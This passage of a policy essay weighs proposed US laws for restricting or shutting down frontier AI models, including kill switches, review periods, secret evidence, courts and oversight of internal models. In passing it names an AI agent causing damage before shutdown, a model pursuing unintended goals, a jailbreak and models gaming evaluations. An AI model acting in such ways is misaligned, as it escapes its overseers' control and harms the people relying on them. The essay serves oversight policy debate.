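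Thierer also doubts that officials could use a kill switch quickly enough to stop a real intrusion. He is probably right, because an AI agent can do a lot of damage while a Secretary consults two other officials. The more useful part of the Kill Switch Act may be its requirement that companies keep a working way to shut down their own systems, which their engineers could use within minutes, without waiting for an order.

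He also compares AI with drones. The United States required years of approvals for commercial drones, and China came to dominate the market. American law doesn't govern Chinese AI models, so a long restriction could hurt an American developer without removing the danger. This is a strong argument against a seven-year approval process, but a weak one against a 30-day hold while the best open models are still several months behind.

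The government could also control what people read by abusing this power. A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because people feared it would threaten speech. An AI order would be narrower, because it would cover only a particular developer's model, and under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could limit the order further to certain uses or users. But many people now get information from these models, and the Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. A law could forbid any condition about lawful political content.

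Other critics object to the triggers. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) argue that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. For the two House bills, this overstates the uncertainty about who would decide, since each names a Secretary. The complaint is fair about when a shutdown would be justified, because the bills define loss of control and imminent risk broadly. Congress could narrow both definitions, for example by requiring that an unintended goal endanger people or important systems. Some uncertainty would remain, as it does in fraud law.

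Some people suspect that large developers support regulation because it keeps out smaller rivals. They have reason to suspect Anthropic, which is putting "substantial financial backing" behind its own proposal. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, supporters of the act reply that its heavier duties depend on how much a company spends on AI, which spares "smaller innovators". A company would have to hire a licensed evaluator only if, over three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI.

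Large companies have also failed to get one of the rules they want most, a single national standard that overrides state AI laws. Trahan's rewrite moves away from such a standard. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

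Early access may be a better way to shut out rivals. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations with approved access to restricted models and finds no published criteria for choosing them. A small security firm that can't get on the list has to compete against firms that can use a better model. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the government publish criteria based on what an organisation does, which would at least let the small firm argue that it qualifies.

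The most serious objection is that officials could play political favourites. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives early access to the Republican National Committee but not to its Democratic counterpart, or who holds back a company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family has invested. These cases are hypothetical, but a judge has already found that officials unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. Independent testing is a partial answer, because an official who treats two models differently despite similar results has to explain why. It works only if outsiders can see the results and a court can act on them.

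### The safeguards, one by one

*Written reasons* take little work, because an official who has good reasons can write them down in an afternoon. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to state the facts behind a final order and publish the order with any necessary redactions. For a provisional order, he needs to state only a "preliminary basis" and doesn't have to publish the order. De Mooy would also require written reasons when officials clear a model, which would help guide other developers.

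*An unclassified statement of criteria* would let developers know what officials are looking for. Officials could publish the kind of attack that worries them and the amount of evidence they need, but keep the test tasks secret so that the test is harder to game. De Mooy notes that export rules have worked this way for decades, with published limits on the strength of encryption and the performance of computers, but secret methods of assessment.

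*An advance ruling* would let a developer learn whether officials would object to a model before spending billions of dollars on it. But nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists, so the ruling would have to be conditional. Officials might promise not to object if the finished model couldn't complete certain attacks and the developer kept it behind certain safeguards. They would also have to keep the promise. The Commerce Department's 2009 advice on online services didn't protect Anthropic in 2026.

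*An expiry date* makes officials justify keeping a restriction. De Mooy wants models to be released by default if a review isn't finished in time. A dangerous model might then reach the public because an office was short of staff, but seriously worried officials could still issue an order under a defined legal power. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day limit is less protective than it looks, because the Secretary can renew an order any number of times without stronger evidence.

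*Security-cleared counsel* can challenge evidence that the government won't make public. In some British courts, a lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret material and argues for the excluded party, but generally can't discuss the material with them. A lawyer might not notice that testers had used the wrong settings on an AI model, so the developer should have a cleared engineer too. Often the evidence needn't be secret from the developer. Anthropic, for example, needed the details of a jailbreak of Fable 5 to fix the fault in its product.

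The FRONTIER Act gives the developer everything the Secretary relied on, but it has no special procedure for classified evidence. Officials might therefore leave classified intelligence out of the case, even if it was their best evidence. Letting representatives with security clearances see it would be fairer to both sides.

*A special court* could review the secret evidence. The usual model is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978 to rule on requests to spy on suspected agents of foreign powers. Its judges can handle secrets and work quickly, but usually hear only from the government. They approved every application to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign, but in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in those applications.

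That court hears only one side because a spy who learned of the request would change his behaviour. A developer already knows that the government has restricted its model, so this reason does not apply. An AI court could use the same secure rooms and experienced judges but hear both sides. With only a handful of cases a year, though, it might be simpler to train a few existing judges instead.

*Reports to Congress* let people outside the executive branch see the secret part of a decision. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to send each order to four committees within three days, with a classified annex if necessary. The Kill Switch Act requires a report but sets no deadline. De Mooy would add public statistics on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided. She would also have the officials' authority expire if they repeatedly failed to report.

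Lawmakers may ignore a report when their own party holds the White House. After January, the committee chairs will come from the other party, which should make them more attentive, though not necessarily fairer. They still couldn't easily reverse a decision. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't cancel an executive decision without passing a law, which the president can veto. Reversing a decision would therefore usually take a two-thirds vote in both houses. Congress would have more power if a law made restrictions expire unless it voted to extend them, but a model might then return to the market because Congress was in recess.

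### Models that never leave the company

Most of these safeguards take effect when a developer announces a release or an official issues an order. A developer's best model may be in use inside the company for months before then. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026 the top companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. The institute generally supports the Trump administration, but it criticises both the June order and the export directive for missing these models. The order's 30-day review applies to models that a company plans to release. The directive named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so Anthropic's foreign employees could apparently have used a more powerful successor the next day.

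The institute offers three remedies. Officials could extend the voluntary reviews to internal models, require companies to give the government access as soon as a model beats their previous best, or ask for regular reports on what the internal models can do. Immediate access would give the government the most information, but a company may produce many slightly better versions in a month, and each would trigger access. A monthly report, with access after a large jump in ability, would give officials most of the important information with less work.

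The AI Kill Switch Act would cover only systems that a company offers to outsiders, so it would exclude a model that the company keeps for internal use. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use too. The Secretary could restrict that use, licensed evaluators would have to examine it, and large developers would send the Commerce Department a summary of its risks every three months.

But the bill counts a developer as large only if it both spends heavily on AI and has revenue above $50 million over three years. The America First Policy Institute gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company that has never released a model and whose work the government therefore cannot see. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell might never have to send in a summary. Congress could fix this by basing the duty on spending or computing power alone. Officials would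 still depend on the company to describe its models honestly, so its employees would also need a safe way to contact them.
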